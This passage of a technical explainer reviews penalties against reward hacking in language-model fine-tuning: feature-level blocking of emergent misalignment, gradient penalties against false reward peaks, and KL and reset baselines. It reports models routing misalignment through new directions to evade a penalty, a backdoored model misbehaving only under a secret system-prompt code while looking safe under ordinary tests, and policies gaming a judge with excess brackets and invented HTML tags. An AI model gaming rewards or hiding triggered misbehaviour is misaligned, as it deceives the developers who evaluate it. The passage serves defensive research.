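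In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) observed this in a language model. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to give bad advice in one field, such as finance, which also made it misaligned in general. To prevent the spread, they searched the model's 20th layer for features that control misalignment. A feature qualified if strengthening it made the original model misaligned and weakening it realigned the fine-tuned model. They selected 20 and penalized the squared amount by which training moved each one in the harmful direction.

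In short runs across six fields, this cut general misalignment by 93%, while incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points and performance on the trained task fell by a relative 4%. This was a better trade-off than a KL penalty gave. But when training continued for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu then investigated how it came back:

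- They froze all the layers after the 20th, and misalignment still returned. Later layers were therefore not needed to get around the penalty.
- They replaced the 20th layer's activations with the original model's while the model was writing, and the misalignment disappeared. The harmful signal was therefore passing through that layer.
- They repeated the search for features and found new ones in the same layer that could also control misalignment. Blocking these along with the original 20 kept misalignment lower throughout the longer training.

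This is strong evidence that training found other directions in the same layer. Evasion was more likely than usual here because the training task was to give harmful advice, which kept pushing the model towards misalignment. A reward model that overrates an exploit pushes in much the same way, but nobody has yet run the equivalent experiment with reinforcement learning.

Misbehaviour can also survive where the penalty doesn't measure it. When Zhao and colleagues used supervised learning to teach a Qwen model to cheat under one prompt, the persona-based penalty reduced cheating under other prompts from 70% to 11%, but cheating stayed above 70% under the training prompt. They also trained a Llama model to misbehave when its system prompt contained a secret code. The penalty reduced misbehaviour without the code from 49% to 5% but left it at 61% with the code, so a developer who tested the model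 only under ordinary prompts would think it was nearly safe.

The simplest precaution is to keep a weak uniform penalty alongside the specific one. In the example with *a* and *b*, adding a coefficient of 0.1 in both directions stops *b* at 1 and holds the exploit's strength at about 0.2, however long training continues. The same coefficient shortens a useful move by only 9% in a direction with a curvature of 1. For a language model, the weak uniform penalty would be a small KL term, which SignCert-PO also needed.

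The developer should also run training well past its planned length at least once, then test the model's behaviour under both the training prompt and other prompts. The penalized quantity is a poor substitute for these tests because the penalty pushes it down during training. In one of six comparisons by Liu and colleagues, the preference for an animal rose slightly while the trait coordinate fell.

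## Penalizing steep gradients when the proxy has false peaks

An optimizer drifts furthest where the proxy is flat, yet some recent methods look for flat regions. Ackermann and colleagues do so to avoid errors in the reward, and *Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) does so to keep a model from concentrating on a few of its correct solutions.

The two views are compatible because they concern different shapes in the proxy. In a flat direction, the proxy barely falls over a long move while the true objective gets steadily worse, which a distance penalty guards against. A penalty on the squared slope guards against sharp false peaks, where the proxy gives a high reward to a narrow set of outputs and much less to similar ones.

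### Both errors in one dimension

Direction B from the three-direction example is flat, with the proxy 0.1*d* − 0.005*d*², which peaks at a distance of 10. An example of a false peak is the proxy *e*^(−(*d* − 0.3)²/0.02), a spike of height 1 centred 0.3 from the start. In both cases the start is the best point under the true objective.

The distance penalty is the Tikhonov penalty with *L* = 0.35. The gradient penalty subtracts ½γ times the squared slope of the proxy, with γ = 0.1. The optimizer then stops at these distances:

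| Proxy | No penalty | Distance penalty | Gradient penalty | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat direction | 10 | 0.28 | 10 | 0.28 |
| Sharp false peak | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The distance penalty fails on the spike because the spike is close. Moving there costs 0.016 and gains almost 1.

The gradient penalty works through the way the slope changes. If *P*′ is the proxy's slope and *P*″ the rate at which that slope increases, the penalized slope is

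*P*′ (1 − γ*P*″)

The slope increases quickly at the foot of the spike. Once *P*″ exceeds 10, the bracket is negative and the optimizer reverses direction. In the flat direction, *P*″ is −0.01, so the optimizer still moves toward 10, very slightly faster than before.

The gradient penalty is zero at the top of a spike because the slope there is zero, so an optimizer that starts within about 0.11 of the top still climbs it. This is a reason to use the penalty from the start of training, before the policy has found an exploit.

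On a hill of the same height but ten times as wide, *P*″ never exceeds 0.45, so the penalty hardly slows the climb. This is useful if the hill is a real improvement, but the optimizer climbs a wide false hill just as easily.

### From flat optima to accurate rewards

Ackermann and colleagues argue in three steps that a gradient penalty keeps a policy where its reward model is accurate:

1. The penalty leads training to a flat maximum, where small changes to the weights barely lower the expected proxy reward.
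2. Small weight changes shift the policy's outputs slightly. If the reward survives such shifts, the proxy rarely gives very different scores to two similar outputs.
3. If the true reward changes smoothly, similar outputs have similar true rewards. Where the proxy scores them very differently, it must be wrong.

The third step has a formula. Let *c* be the most by which the true rewards of two similar outputs can differ, and *K* a larger gap in their proxy scores. If a fraction *p* of the policy's output pairs are similar but have proxy scores more than *K* apart, then

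excess loss ≥ 2 ( σ(*K*) − σ(*c*) )² *p*

where σ is the logistic function. The excess loss is how much worse the reward model predicts preferences between the policy's outputs than a perfect one would. With *c* = 0.1, *K* = 2 and *p* = 5%, it is at least 0.013 nats.

This is only a minimum. Removing the sharp pairs lowers it to zero, but the reward model may still be wrong for other reasons, such as a wide false hill, which has no sharp pairs.

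The second step also assumes that actions are continuous, like the force on a robot's joint, and normally distributed around a mean. Text is discrete and has no obvious measure of distance. In mathematics, changing one digit can turn a right answer into a wrong one, so even a perfect checker has sharp peaks. The proof also assumes that the proxy's slope changes gradually, and the guarantee weakens as the proxy gets sharper. The case for using the penalty on language models therefore rests on experiments.

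Images fit the theory better, since they vary continuously. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that people tend to like images less where the reward is sharper, and that training on a smoothed reward improved results. Its human study had only 17 evaluators.

### The update and its cost

Computing the gradient of a squared gradient exactly is expensive. Karakida, Takase and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning*, studied a cheaper estimate, which Ackermann and colleagues adopted. For a loss, which training minimizes, one update goes as follows:

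1. Compute the gradient *g*₁ at the current weights.
2. Move the weights a small way uphill, by ε*g*₁, and compute the gradient *g*₂ there.
3. Restore the weights and update them with *g*₁ + γ(*g*₂ − *g*₁)/ε.

Suppose the optimizer in the spike example is at 0.1, where the proxy's slope is 2.71. With ε = 0.001, the trial move takes it back to 0.0973, where the slope is 2.60, a change of −0.11. Dividing this change by ε and multiplying by γ gives −10.9. Adding the original slope gives about −8.2, so the optimizer retreats.

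The formula in Ackermann and colleagues' paper halves γ, but their pseudocode doesn't, so a developer who copies their settings should check which version the code uses. In the pseudocode, setting γ equal to ε leaves only *g*₂, which makes the update nearly the same as in sharpness-aware minimization, the method Kim and colleagues build on.

The second gradient roughly doubles the computation needed for an update. In reinforcement learning this matters little, because generating text takes most of the time. In one of Ackermann and colleagues' setups, the update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, but generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the whole step became only about 1% longer. They reuse the same responses for both gradients. Generating new ones for *g*₂ would nearly double the running time, and in their test the best result was lower when they did this. The method needs no reference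 model.

### Why resets may help

Before adding an explicit penalty, Ackermann and colleagues studied reference resets on Reddit summaries, with an eight-billion-parameter gold reward model. These are win rates against the reference summaries:

| Method | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Fixed KL penalty | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
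| Reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Resets weaken the long-run pull towards the initial model, but that can't fully explain why they improve the gold reward. A run with resets and a coefficient of 0.3 reached about the same proxy reward after 1,200 steps as a run with a fixed reference and a coefficient of 0.06, but the gold reward was clearly higher with resets.

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to flatness. After each reset, the gradient norm (the gradient's length over all the weights) jumped while the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the norm, the sharpness of the optimum and the reward model's loss on the policy's outputs all fell. Longer rounds between resets also gave better results, as this explanation predicts.

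The proposed cause is that ordinary gradient descent already penalizes steep gradients, as *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (Barrett and Dherin, 2020) found. Because its steps have finite size, it behaves as if the loss included an extra term, which *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) gives as a quarter of the step size times the squared gradient norm. But these runs used the Adam optimizer, and *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) finds that Adam's corresponding term typically hinders shrinking the gradient. The measurements link a falling gradient norm to a more accurate reward model, but why the norm falls is still unclear.

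### Results with an explicit penalty

Ackermann and colleagues next trained Qwen models on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and also judged the results. They stopped every method early:

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
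| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The gradient penalty did best at every model size, though by less than two points for the smaller models. In two repeats of the whole 1.5B pipeline, with new starting policies and reward models, it beat KL each time, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. With the most accurate reward model, however, resets did best, at 42.4% against 40.2%. This fits the idea that a gradient penalty is most useful when the proxy is poor.

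The third set of experiments used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one version a program checked the answers, and in the other a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters judged them while seeing the correct solution. The table gives true accuracy:

| Method | Program, 0.5B | Program, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
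| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Even the program's reward was a flawed proxy, because correct formatting could earn 3 points and a correct answer only 2. The unpenalized 0.5B model formatted its answers almost perfectly, while the model with the gradient penalty did slightly worse on formatting and better on mathematics. Unpenalized models trained with the judge learned to add excess brackets and made-up HTML tags, which raised the judge's scores.

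The 1.9% is an end-of-run figure, so it overstates what the penalty adds. The paper plots one unpenalized judge run, for the 0.5B model, and its accuracy peaked early and then fell. The KL penalty was also tuned less here. Its coefficient was fixed at 0.05, and the gradient penalty used a higher learning rate. The 1.5B figures come from single runs. Still, a lead of 12 to 17 points over KL with a weak judge is large.

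However, in a side experiment on the summarization task, with a single run per setting, the gradient penalty's best score for Pythia 1B was 58.4%. If this is the same win rate as in the resets table, the gradient penalty did worse than an ordinary KL penalty (62.2%) and far worse than resets (78.1%).

### Exploits that are not narrow

Ackermann and colleagues concede that a flat but wrong region would defeat the method, and that the penalty could even steer training towards it. They saw no such case. In a later experiment by Deng and colleagues, though, gradient regularization only briefly delayed the use of a loophole. (The paper's first title had "Prevents" where the published one has "Mitigates", which suits the evidence better.)

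A loophole that works on every prompt may be such a region, since small changes in the policy don't stop it from earning reward. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) use a toy model to show how much the breadth of an exploit matters. They trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted one wrong answer to each. At the start, 12.8% of the rewarded answers were wrong. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training cut this to 2.5%, because the other problems penalized that answer and all the problems share the same weights. When every problem accepted the same wrong answer, no problem penalized it. At a higher learning rate, its share rose by 60 percentage points, while the problem-specific errors still shrank.

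A KL penalty did not help with the narrow errors. With a coefficient of 0.3, it kept the wrong answers at their original share of rewarded answers, and accuracy was 82% instead of 98%. The study didn't test a gradient penalty, and it uses "narrow" to mean that an error affects few prompts, not that it sits on a steep peak. Still, the result is a reason to look first for exploits that work everywhere, since neither training nor a gradient penalty is likely to remove them.

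### Reading the gradient norm

In the judge experiment, the gradient norm rose as the hacking began, so it could serve as a warning sign that takes little compute. However, a simple case shows two limits. Suppose an exploit scores 1, everything else scores 0, and the policy produces the exploit with probability *p*. The slope of the expected reward along the exploit's logit is *p*(1 − *p*), which is about 0.01 when *p* is 1%, 0.25 at 50%, and about 0.01 again at 99%. The norm therefore rises while the exploit spreads and falls once it has taken over. It would follow the same curve for a useful new skill that scores 1, so the norm alone can't distinguish the two.

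A low gradient norm therefore doesn't prove safety, since it can also mean that the policy is learning little. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves that the gradient for a prompt nearly vanishes whenever the policy's responses to it get similar rewards, even if those rewards are poor. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that when rewards vary little, both the proxy and the true reward improve slowly.

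A rising norm can also come from a fault in the training system. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on mathematics and saw the norm climb around a collapse at about step 300. They trace the climb to noisy gradients, which grew along with numerical differences between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them. Lowering the learning rate in stages kept the norm stable.

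No threshold for the gradient norm carries over between models. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) points out that rewriting a network's parameters can make the same solution look sharp or flat. If a developer replaces a weight *w* with 10*v*, the slope along *v* is ten times the slope along *w*, though the policy is identical. Developers should therefore compare the norm only with earlier values from the same run. If it keeps rising, they should check for numerical faults and have people judge fresh samples.

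### When to use both penalties

A learned reward model or a model used as a judge probably has both flat directions and false peaks, so it makes sense to start with a small KL penalty alongside the gradient penalty. The KL penalty may also preserve the model's other abilities, but Ackermann and colleagues didn't test this. If a reliable program checks the answers, the gradient penalty alone is worth trying first, because the KL penalty lowered the 0.5B model's accuracy on GSM8K.

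Ackermann and colleagues tested the gradient penalty only without a KL penalty, and Deng and colleagues only with a very weak one (coefficient 0.001). Nobody has yet shown how strong each penalty should be when a developer combines them. Until someone does, a developer should train with each penalty alone and with both together, then compare the best checkpoints as in the test against early stopping.
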